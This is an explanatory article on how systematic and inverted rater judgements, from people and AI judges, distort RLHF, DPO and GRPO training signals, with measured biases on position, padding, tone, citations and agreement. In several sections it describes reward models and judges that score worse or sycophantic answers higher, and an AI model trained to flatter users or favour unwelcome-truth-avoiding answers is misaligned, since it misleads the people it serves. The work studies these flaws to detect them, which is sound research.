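# Systematic rater bias and inverted judgements in the feedback that trains AI systems

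## How ratings become a training signal, and the ways ratings go wrong

A large language model is first trained to predict text. This pre-training, on a vast body of writing, enables it to continue almost any passage, but not to reliably follow instructions, stay truthful or decline harmful requests. Developers work on those qualities in a later stage called post-training, much of which relies on ratings. The model writes answers, a rater judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rated answers more likely. A rater is anything that makes these judgements, whether a person, another AI model or a program. The model being trained is called the policy.

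Some rater mistakes only weaken the training signal, so training takes longer or needs more data. Others change the signal's direction, so more data and longer training make the policy worse. Both kinds can produce the same overall accuracy figure, which makes them hard to tell apart from that figure alone.

### From judgements to a reward

The best-known way to train AI on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, people compare possible outputs. Second, where several people judged the same outputs, the developer combines their votes. Third, a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict the verdicts so that it can score outputs nobody has rated. Fourth, reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards outputs with high scores. Developers mostly ask for comparisons because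 choosing the better of two outputs is easier than rating one from 1 to 7, and because, as *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) notes, different people use such scales differently.

The bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer to a prompt x has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

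$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{\exp r(x,A)}{\exp r(x,A) + \exp r(x,B)} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1.8 gives about 86%. The developer fits the reward model by finding scores that make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the recorded winner and y_l the recorded loser. If the rater picked the worse answer, that answer is entered as y_w, and fitting pushes its score up.

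The reinforcement learning step usually includes a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, normally the policy before this step. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to its training data.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra: under the penalised objective, the best policy for a given reward also reveals that reward, up to a term that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So the policy can learn from the pairs directly, by minimising

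$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π is the probability that the policy gives an answer, π_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each update makes the recorded winner more likely and the recorded loser less likely, and the push is strongest on pairs that the policy currently ranks the other way round from the label. That is sensible when the label is right. When the label is backwards and the policy had the order right, the same rule gives the bad label extra weight.

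Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use AI judges, which are language models that do the rating. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early large example, used 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 comparisons by a language model for harmlessness. The judge received a conversation, two candidate replies and one of 16 written principles, such as an instruction to pick the less harmful reply, and had to choose (A) or (B). The developers used the judge's probabilities for the two options as the label, so a label could be 70–30 rather than all or nothing. The later training steps were the same as in RLHF, so an AI judge's mistakes reach the policy in the same way as a human rater's, though the mistakes themselves may differ.

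The remaining route is a verifier, which marks an output right or wrong, typically by matching a final answer against a known solution or by running unit tests on code. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which such a check replaces the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that real verifiers still reject some correct answers (false negatives) and accept some incorrect ones (false positives). Unit tests rarely cover every case, and an answer checker can fail to recognise a correct number in an unexpected format.

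*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) describes the spread of rubric rewards to fields such as medicine, law and finance, where no program can check an answer. A rubric lists criteria with weights, positive for merits and negative for faults. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria met, divided by the total positive weight. Suppose a rubric has two merits worth 5 and 3 and one fault worth −2. An answer with the first merit and the fault earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. If the judge overlooks the fault, the answer earns 5/8, or 0.625.

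### One step of reinforcement learning

Many current systems turn scores into model updates with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method, PPO, trains an additional network, often as large as the model itself, to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

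One step goes as follows. The policy writes a group of answers to a prompt (*DeepSeekMath* used 64). The rater scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives each answer its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Finally, it adjusts the policy to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

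A perfect verifier scoring a group of eight answers, two of them correct, gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one wrong answer, all three accepted answers get +1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The mistake rewards the wrong answer as much as the correct ones and reduces the correct answers' advantage by about a quarter. If the verifier accepts all eight, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

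Because only relative scores count, some errors cancel out. A judge that adds half a point to every answer changes no advantage. Similarly, for preference training, Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Errors do damage only when they affect two answers to the same prompt differently.

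### Kinds of error

An error is random if its chance can depend on whether the answer is good, but not on anything else about the question or the answer. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for verifiers, and it is stricter than everyday usage. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) counts ambiguity in a text as a source of random error, but mistakes that cluster on ambiguous texts are not random under the strict definition, because they depend on the question. Random errors can still be more common on bad answers than on good ones. A verifier that wrongly accepts 30% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones makes only random errors if those percentages are the same for every kind of question and answer.

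An error is systematic if it recurs whenever the question or answer has a particular property. For example, a judge may favour long answers or misread one dialect. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models human raters whose chance of a reversed preference depends on the content of the pair and how its two answers relate. The rater's condition can also be a source of systematic error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether one person's labels shift as that person's state changes during the work. Tiredness would add systematic error if it led someone to favour whichever answer is quicker to read, but random error if it caused slips on everything equally.

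Systematic error does not always ruin the training signal. A judge who errs on 5% of short answers and 30% of long ones is biased but still right more often than wrong on both. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) simulates flipped labels concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. The learned preference still pointed in the right direction when the features followed a bell curve, though this result depends on the shape of the data.

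Inverted judgement is worse: the rater favours the worse answer more often than the better one. Raters who are inverted on all kinds of items are rare and fairly easy to catch, since a handful of questions with known answers would expose them. Local inversion, in which a rater is reliable on most items but inverted on one class of them, is harder to catch.

### Measuring how much a rating is worth

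For a rater who accepts or rejects, two numbers describe performance. The true-positive rate is the share of good answers that the rater accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of bad answers that the rater accepts. Their difference is Youden's index, J:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} = 1 - (\text{false-negative rate}) - (\text{false-positive rate})$$

A perfect rater has J = 1. A rater whose verdicts carry no information has J = 0, because good and bad answers have the same chance of being accepted. A rater with J below 0 is more likely to accept a bad answer than a good one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) call this inverted or anti-informative in *Rate or Fate?*. In their model of training, the sign of J determines whether the policy improves or deteriorates.

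A verifier can have high accuracy but a low J. If 90% of answers are good, a verifier that accepts every answer is 90% accurate, but its true and false positive rates are both 1, so its J is 0.

Comparisons have no accept or reject, but the same index applies. Let *e* be the flip rate, the share of comparisons in which the recorded preference is the reverse of the correct one, and treat each comparison as the claim "the first answer is better". When the claim is true, the rater endorses it with probability 1 − *e*. When it is false, the rater endorses it with probability *e*. The first figure is a true-positive rate and the second a false-positive rate, so

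$$J = (1 - e) - e = 1 - 2e$$

A rater who leans towards whichever answer comes first will have a different flip rate for each order of the answers. If both orders are equally common, the formula still holds with *e* as the average of the two rates. A flip rate of 10% leaves 0.8 of the signal, a rate of 50% leaves none, and a higher rate makes the signal negative.

### Good on average, inverted on a tenth

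Suppose a rater judges 1,000 comparisons. On 900 ordinary ones, the rater is right 95% of the time. On the other 100, the correct answer tells users something unwelcome, such as that their business plan will fail or that a cherished belief is false, and the rater is right only 20% of the time.

| Comparisons | Number | Judged correctly | Accuracy | 1 − 2*e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 855 | 95% | 0.90 |
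| Correct answer unwelcome | 100 | 20 | 20% | −0.60 |
| All | 1,000 | 875 | 87.5% | 0.75 |

An accuracy of 87.5% and an index of 0.75 look respectable even though the rater is inverted on a tenth of the data, which contains 80 of the 125 errors. A different rater who made random errors on 12.5% of all comparisons would have the same totals but would be a useful guide everywhere, including on unwelcome truths. No statistic computed from the totals can distinguish these two raters. The overall figure also gives little warning as the bad class grows. With these accuracies, unwelcome answers would have to make up 60% of the data before the average fell to chance.

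Real scoring models show the same pattern, if less dramatically. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was known. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that each answer comes in three styles (short, long, and long with formatting), which gives nine combinations per pair. In the three "hard" combinations, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model at the time, was right on 70.1% of comparisons overall but only 46.6% of the hard ones, where guessing would give 50%. On the index, those results are about 0.40 and −0.07. The inversion is slight, and the benchmark includes hard pairs by design, so the result does not show how often they occur in training. It does show that a reward model with a respectable average can still score the worse answer higher more often than not in one class of comparisons.

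### Wrong by what standard?

All of these quantities depend on there being a correct answer. In the example above, "correct" meant factually correct. If the standard had been "the answer this user would enjoy more", the same 80 votes might well have been right. A rater is inverted only relative to a stated standard, and developers often leave the standard vague when they collect preference data.

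Coyne separates three roles that annotators can play, and what counts as an error depends on the role. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' view is then the standard, and they can overrule a rater who departs from it. Annotators may instead provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. If 70 of 100 people call a statement true and 30 call it false, one of the groups is mistaken. But if the aim is to learn how a community sees a joke, and 70 find it acceptable and 30 find it offensive, nobody has made an error and the split is the finding. Finally, annotators may have authority, as a representative panel that decides what the system should do. No correct answer exists before the panel votes, so a flip rate could only count slips such as clicking the wrong button.

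Good labels can become bad ones when the standard for judging replies changes. In the work that preceded *Constitutional AI*, the developers had asked people to choose the more harmless reply. A refusal such as "I can't answer that" is harmless, and the developers later concluded that the instruction had probably produced a good deal of data favouring evasion. For their new comparison tests, they told raters to prefer the reply that engaged with the question when both were similarly harmless. Votes for the canned refusal that had been sound under the old standard were now backwards in one recognisable class of prompts. The human-feedback preference models in the study still used data from the earlier period.

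Not all disagreement between raters is error. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) defines errors as labels given for invalid reasons, such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, and calls legitimate disagreement human label variation. It cites an analysis by Zhang and colleagues of two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which found disagreement in over 30% of the examples and classed fewer than a quarter of those disagreements as pure annotation error. Treating every minority vote as a flip would therefore overstate the flip rate considerably. It would also be a mistake to attribute every disagreement to values, because that would excuse a rater who marks false statements as true.

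Votes alone are not enough to separate errors from variation. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tried to separate them on a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explained each label and later assessed whether the explanations held up. A label counted as an error if the annotator who gave it no longer stood by it, while conflicting labels that survived the check counted as variation. This method catches slips well, but it cannot catch a rater who is sincerely and consistently wrong, because that rater will endorse the same explanation again.

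Even a clearly stated standard can be unattainable in practice. Plesner and colleagues distinguish an ideal verifier, which would always return the truth and which nobody has, from the "golden" verifiers they used as a reference (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5). They stress that agreement with these models is not the same as correctness. Two human experts reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes. This is reassuring about Opus's overall accuracy, but it is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. If Opus inverted its verdicts on a class of items that made up one in a hundred, the sample would probably have included none of them.

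## How bias in human raters and AI judges is detected

A random sample of verdicts can miss a small class of errors, so researchers who suspect a particular bias test for it directly. They change a feature that should not affect the verdict, or find data in which it already varies, and check whether the verdicts change with it.

### Swapping the order of two answers

The simplest test is to show a judge the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, while keeping the question, instructions and wording fixed. A judge who goes by content picks the same answer both times. If the judge instead picks the first answer shown both times, or the second both times, the choice depended on the order, which is called position bias.

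Researchers report position bias in two ways. The inconsistency rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the winner. The net preference is the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the first position. If a judge picks the first position in both orders on 20% of pairs and the second in both orders on another 20%, the inconsistency rate is 40% but the net preference is zero, so a low net preference does not rule out position bias.

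Judges also change some verdicts when they see the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, account for this by sending every unaltered prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change after the swap, and call the difference the excess. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on repetition, an excess of 6 points.

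On this measure, position bias has fallen sharply in general-purpose language models. Over 439 pairs, the excess was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) audited 21 judges in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers, the net preference ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges they tested for inconsistency, the median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set with objectively correct answers. The studies they cite from 2024 and 2025 found rates of 25% to 50%.

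Position bias is still a problem for some judges and some kinds of text. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 picked the same position in both orders on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on SummEval, a dataset of summaries, and found that its two verdicts disagreed on 908 pairs. On 794 of these it chose the answer shown second both times, and on one it chose the answer shown first both times. Yet the same model had a net preference of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench in the audit by Norman and colleagues, so a good result on one kind of text is weak evidence about another. Small models can be much worse. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency on 1,120 pairs and found 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

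Position bias is also common in typed decision models, a new class of judge that returns a probability for each permitted option instead of writing text. They are far cheaper than ordinary AI judges, which makes them attractive for large-scale rating. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight of these models, and all had a position bias, with an excess of 8 to 24 points, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order.

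A swap test can miss position bias if the pairs are too easy. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) used a stronger and a weaker model for its swap check and acknowledges that a clear difference in quality could have masked an effect that is strongest in near-ties. The test can also miss shifts too small to change the winner. In the study by Lukassen and colleagues, on roughly a fifth of the swapped pairs, the typical typed decision model kept its verdict but its probability moved by more than 10 points. Such shifts matter when a developer uses the probability itself as a reward. The test also cannot detect a judge who prefers the worse answer in both orders, because the verdict stays the same.

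Position bias mostly weakens the training signal. A verdict that follows position is right in one order and wrong in the other, so if the order is random, these verdicts contribute nothing on average. GPT-5.2's 55.6% means that at most 44.4% of the pairs carried information, which caps the index 1 − 2*e* at 0.44 but cannot push it below zero. If the order is fixed, the errors no longer cancel out. *Pinned and Still Unstable* always placed a reference answer first and the candidate second in its main comparisons, so any position preference would have favoured the same side every time.

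Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders of the answers cancels position bias. Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the order is swapped is riskier. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this lowered judges' accuracy by 4 to 13 points on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better, because it discarded correct verdicts.

### Editing one feature of an answer

Bias toward features of the answers can be tested in the same way. A researcher takes a pair of answers where the better one is known and rewrites one of them to change a single feature while keeping its content fixed. If the judge's verdict changes more often than it does when the judge sees the original pair again, the judge is responding to the feature.

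Whether a test detects a bias can depend on which answer the researcher edits. CALM, a benchmark built for the AI judges of 2024, added padding to the worse answer. This exposes a judge that favours padding, but one that penalises it becomes more likely to pick the better answer and so looks robust. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded each answer in turn.

They found that the 2026 models tend to mark down padded answers, whereas studies up to 2024 had repeatedly found that AI judges favour longer ones. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, while padding the worse one changed at most 3. Since the padding added no information, this is a bias against redundant words rather than against length itself. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy fell from 86% to 72% when the worse answer was padded, still favours longer answers.

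Other edits had larger effects. Rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone changed between 29% and 38% of the 2026 models' verdicts, almost always because the judge rejected the emotional version. Adding an invented citation to the better answer changed between 26% and 35%, again because the judges marked that answer down. GPT-3.5 Turbo, by contrast, had been more likely to choose an answer with a citation.

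Sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering someone, is harder to isolate. One related test adds a sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer. The 2026 language models changed only 1 to 6 verdicts per 100 in response, but some typed decision models changed many more. Qwen3.8-27B changed 6, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed decision models derived from it, changed 26 and 27. Turning a general model into a specialised judge can evidently introduce a bias, though the experiment cannot show which part of the conversion caused it. The test also does not show how a judge treats answers that flatter the user. Testing that would require two versions of a reply with the same facts and advice, one with added praise.

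Sometimes a preference is reasonable up to a point, and researchers need a human baseline to judge whether it is excessive. *Judging the Judges* compared how often AI judges and people favour answers with markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. GPT-4o chose the formatted version 53% of the time, within 3 percentage points of the human rate. The other four judges chose it so much more often than people did that formatting could outweigh real differences in quality in close comparisons.

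The weakness of every paired edit is the assumption that nothing else about the answer changed. One of the angry rewrites, for an arithmetic problem about the prices of two cars, began "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" A user could reasonably prefer the calm version. Similarly, a researcher can test for a preference for assertive answers by deleting the hedges from one copy, but if the evidence was uncertain, the hedged copy was more accurate.

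### Regressing verdicts on features

Regression needs no edited answers. It uses the differences that already exist between pairs and estimates how strongly each one predicts the verdict. A typical model is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ chosen})}{P(B \text{ chosen})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\Delta\text{length} + \beta_2\,\Delta\text{quality}$$

where Δ means A's value minus B's. Nothing is physically held constant. The quality term does that job statistically, and a positive β₁ means that the rater favours longer answers even among pairs with the same measured difference in quality. If quality is missing or badly measured, β₁ absorbs part of it, because longer answers are often more complete.

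Norman and colleagues used the simplest version, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict, which was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Chance produces correlations of about 0.02 in a sample the size of MT-Bench, so the results are indistinguishable from zero. They cover only one prompt template and one benchmark, and the researchers warn against treating length bias as solved. The results are also compatible with the aversion to padding that Lukassen and colleagues found, because a judge who rewards useful detail and punishes repetition can show no correlation with length.

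Regression can also detect a preference for agreement in human raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites an analysis of existing human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's views. Because nobody had edited the replies to differ only in agreement, other differences between them could explain the association.

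Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four AI judges score pairs of responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They used regression to measure how well the scores explained the verdicts. Between 26% (GPT-4o-mini) and 90% (DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning) of the variation in the verdicts remained unexplained. Conciseness had little effect on the verdicts, although the instructions listed it as a criterion.

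If the criterion scores leave a large share of a judge's verdicts unexplained, the judge may not be applying the stated criteria, but the unexplained share could come from random error as easily as from a hidden preference. A small unexplained share doesn't rule out bias. If a judge likes an answer's style and so scores it higher on correctness, the criterion scores will explain the verdict, but both will carry the same bias. Feuer and colleagues found correlations above 0.93 between most criteria, as one would expect if judges formed a general impression and scored everything to match.

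### Comparing a judge's own answers with other answers

An AI judge may favour text that it wrote. It may also choose its own answers because they are better, so researchers give the same comparisons to other raters and subtract how often those raters choose the judge's answers from how often the judge does. If a judge chooses its own answers 70% of the time and human experts choose them 60% of the time, the self-preference is 10 percentage points.

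The comparison answers stay fixed while the rater varies. The result depends on how good the other raters are. If they share the judge's preferences, perhaps because they are related models, the win rate they award will rise along with the judge's and hide the bias. If they miss errors that the judge spots, the judge's better accuracy may look like favouritism.

Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models recognise and favour their own writing. The large audits of 2026 did not retest this. Norman and colleagues measured only position and length, and Lukassen and colleagues left self-preference out because typed decision models write no answers of their own. Lukassen and colleagues did test whether a claimed author affects verdicts, by labelling the worse answer with the name of a strong recent model and the better one with the name of an older model. The labels changed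 at most 6 verdicts per 100 for the 2026 language models, and up to 21 for the typed decision models. The language models' low rate is reassuring, but a judge that ignores names could still favour its own style in unlabelled text.

### Searching for biases nobody has named

All of these tests require someone to suspect the bias beforehand. Newer methods start from the preference data and look for whatever distinguishes preferred responses from rejected ones. An early example, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), generated written principles to explain a set of preferences and had AI annotators apply them. People could then read the principles and look for unwanted ones.

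More recent work uses sparse autoencoders. A language model represents a text as a long list of numbers, h, in which any single number has little meaning on its own. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite h as a combination of a few features, f, from a large dictionary. *SteerRM* (2026) gives the training objective as

$$\|h - \text{Dec}(f)\|^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h from the features, and the second penalises using many features at once. When few features are active in each text, people can often work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

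To apply this to ratings, researchers encode both answers in each pair and select the features that predict which one wins. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* did this for six datasets and found that 5 to 10 concepts, such as "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers", accounted for much of the preference signal. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach and separates the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its raters express. If no pair contains one joke and one serious answer, the data cannot reveal even a strong taste for jokes.

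Preferences differ greatly between groups of raters. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informality, while annotators for the HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets disfavour them. Users of LMArena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbot answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Many of these votes are backwards in terms of safety, and relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance. This result is stronger evidence than the feature list alone, because the researchers changed the labels and observed a difference in the trained model.

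The method also works on AI judges. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* compared several ways of extracting concepts from the judges' preferences and found that sparse autoencoders gave substantially more interpretable features than the others. But a feature that predicts winning may not have caused the win. Headers might attract votes, or better writers might use more headers. Comparing the same answer with and without headers can separate the two explanations, so feature discovery is most useful for finding features to test this way. *SteerRM* combines these steps in reward models by generating pairs that differ in format, finding the internal features that respond to the difference, and suppressing them when the model scores an answer.

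### Tracing a bias to particular labels

Knowing that a reward model likes long answers does not reveal which labels taught it to. An influence function estimates how the model's errors would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied it to preference data. For training comparison dᵢ, the influence is

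$$\mathcal{I}(d_i) = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

Here ∇ℓᵢ describes how changing the model's parameters affects its loss on that comparison, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the curvature of the overall training loss. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ predicts how the parameters would shift if the comparison had more weight. Multiplying by ∇L_val gives the predicted change in loss on a separate validation set with trusted preferences. A positive value means that the label makes the model worse on that set.

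The validation set determines what the method finds. To look for length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. They took 15,000 training comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. A second experiment reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers and used 171 validation comparisons. Given a randomly chosen reversed label and a randomly chosen untouched one, the influence score ranks the reversed label as more harmful about 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would give 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%.

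Planted errors are easier to interpret than real ones, so the researchers also examined the original human labels. Of the 100 labels that looked most harmful on the concise validation set, human reviewers judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The flagged labels were wrong far more often than the random ones, but reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 and spoiled 38, so the method works better for choosing labels to review.

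It worked with as few as 50 validation examples, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues took their validation examples from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the 80% figure fell to 62%. Any mistake in the validation set also affects the results. For example, a set that favors brevity where detail is needed would lead the researcher to flag good labels. Influence functions can therefore locate the source of a bias that someone has already described, but they are less suited to discovering an unknown one.

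### Changes in a rater during a session

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* examines how sustained stress affects raters' judgements, whereas most research on human bias treats it as a stable trait of the rater, such as a belief or a cultural background. Someone who spends hours with distressing material may come to favour immediate, intense emotional validation over a more measured reply. The strain might come from the comparisons themselves or carry over from other work, such as labelling harmful content for the same contractor.

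In the proposal's model, a rater in state *s* has a preference probability p_s, and the reward model learns from the average of p_s over all the states raters worked in. Suppose a rested rater picks the better reply 80% of the time and a strained rater picks it 40% of the time. If half the labels come from strained raters, the average is 60%, a weak but correct signal. If strained raters supply more than three-quarters of the labels, the average drops below 50% and the signal reverses.

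That arithmetic holds if such shifts exist, but it is still a hypothesis that they occur in preference data. Earlier studies have shown something different, that annotators' beliefs and identities affect their labels. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and little comes from preference ranking. The paper also proposes a signature for detecting the shifts in model outputs, based on features such as how early and how strongly a reply validates the user's feelings. The signature has not yet been shown to be reliable or valid, and the paper presents its five predictions, audit protocol and pilot study as plans for future work.

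Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing directly whether fatigue biases raters. They often include timestamps but seldom record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier, and some lack reliable rater identifiers. Auditing a finished model's outputs does not require these records, but an emotionally intense style could have many causes besides tired raters. A more direct experiment would give raters the same comparisons at randomly chosen points in a session and check whether their preferences shift in a consistent direction.

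### When a bias reverses the verdict

A bias reverses a verdict only when it pulls towards the worse answer and outweighs the difference in quality. The Bradley-Terry model makes the condition exact. Let *q* be the quality gap in favour of the better answer, *d* the number of words by which the better answer is longer, and *b* the rater's preference for each additional word. Then

$$P(\text{better answer chosen}) = \sigma(q + b\,d)$$

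This falls below 50% only when *bd* is less than −*q*. If *q* is 1 and *b* is 0.005, the worse answer must be more than 200 words longer before the rater is more likely to choose it. When the better answer is longer, the same bias makes the rater more accurate. If the rater is biased against length, the pattern reverses, and the rater may prefer the worse answer when the better one is longer.

Lukassen and colleagues made the same edits to both answers, so their data can be used to check this in current judges. The table gives the median accuracy of their five language models from 2026.

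| Edit | Accuracy before | Edit on worse answer | Edit on better answer | 1 − 2*e*, edit on better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 97% | 98% | 85% | 0.70 |
| Invented citation | 67% | 89% | 31% | −0.38 |
| Emotional tone | 97% | 99% | 30% | −0.40 |

All five models have a bias against padding, but it only weakens their verdicts. The other two edits cause local inversion, pushing the index well below zero when they are made to the better answer. Yet if citations were added to the better answer in half the pairs and to the worse answer in the other half, accuracy would be about 60%, not far below the 67% that the judges achieved without citations.

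Even these negative figures depend on the better answer still being better after the edit. The citations were fake and some were implausible, so a judge that is strict about factual accuracy might be right to penalise them. In the tone test, both original answers reached the correct result and differed mainly in clarity and coherence. An angry or fearful rewrite could easily damage both qualities, and if it did, the judges were right to switch. Lukassen and colleagues collected no new human ratings of the edited pairs, so their experiment shows that the judges react strongly to tone and citations, but not how many of the changed verdicts were mistakes.

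## What a reward model learns from flipped comparisons

A reward model learns different things from a biased rater and a careless one, even if both produce the same number of wrong labels. Random flips weaken the preferences it learns, but when the flips follow a pattern, the model learns to give higher scores to whatever the rater wrongly favoured.

### Random flips shrink the margin

Suppose that a careful rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability *p*, and that random error then reverses each label with probability *e*. A can become the recorded winner in two ways: the rater prefers A and the label survives, or the rater prefers B and the label flips. The recorded probability is therefore

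$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

With enough data, the reward model fits p̃ rather than *p*. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the margin (the gap between the two scores) is then log(p̃/(1 − p̃)). For *p* = 0.9, this gives:

| Flip rate *e* | Recorded probability | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.32 |

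At a flip rate of 20%, the margin is about half its true size, but A still ranks first. At 60%, B ranks first. The ranking always reverses once the flip rate *e* passes 50%. Rearranging the formula gives p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½), so random flips multiply the true preference's distance from ½ by 1 − 2*e*, which is negative only when *e* is above 50%.

Large margins shrink the most. The recorded probability cannot exceed 1 − *e*, so at a flip rate of 20% no learned margin can exceed log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. A true margin of 5 falls to 1.36, and a true margin of 2.20 falls to 1.05. The reward model still ranks better responses above worse ones, but it scores a much better response only slightly higher than a better one.

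The policy also moves less from the reference model. Under the penalised objective, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by exp(margin/β). With β = 0.5, this factor is 81 for clean labels and 8 when 20% of labels are flipped.

More data can compensate for random flips, but the amount needed rises steeply with the flip rate. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that, at a flip rate of *e*, a corrected version of DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%.

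Rates of that size are plausible. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) found that human annotators agreed with domain experts about 70% of the time and a group of AI annotators about 64%. If the experts were always right and the errors were random, training would need about 6 times the data with the human labels and 13 times with the AI labels. Those are probably overestimates, since some of the disagreement may have been legitimate.

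### Flips tied to a feature

When errors depend on a feature, each class of comparisons has its own flip rate. Take the earlier example of a rater who is right on 95% of 900 ordinary comparisons but on only 20% of the 100 where the correct answer is unwelcome. A reward model that could not distinguish the two classes would fit the overall accuracy of 87.5%, with a margin of 1.95 in favour of the correct answer on every comparison. A model that could distinguish them would fit a margin of 2.94 on the ordinary comparisons and −1.39 on the others. The more capable model therefore learns to score unwelcome correct answers below incorrect ones. More data from the same rater would only make its estimate of −1.39 more precise.

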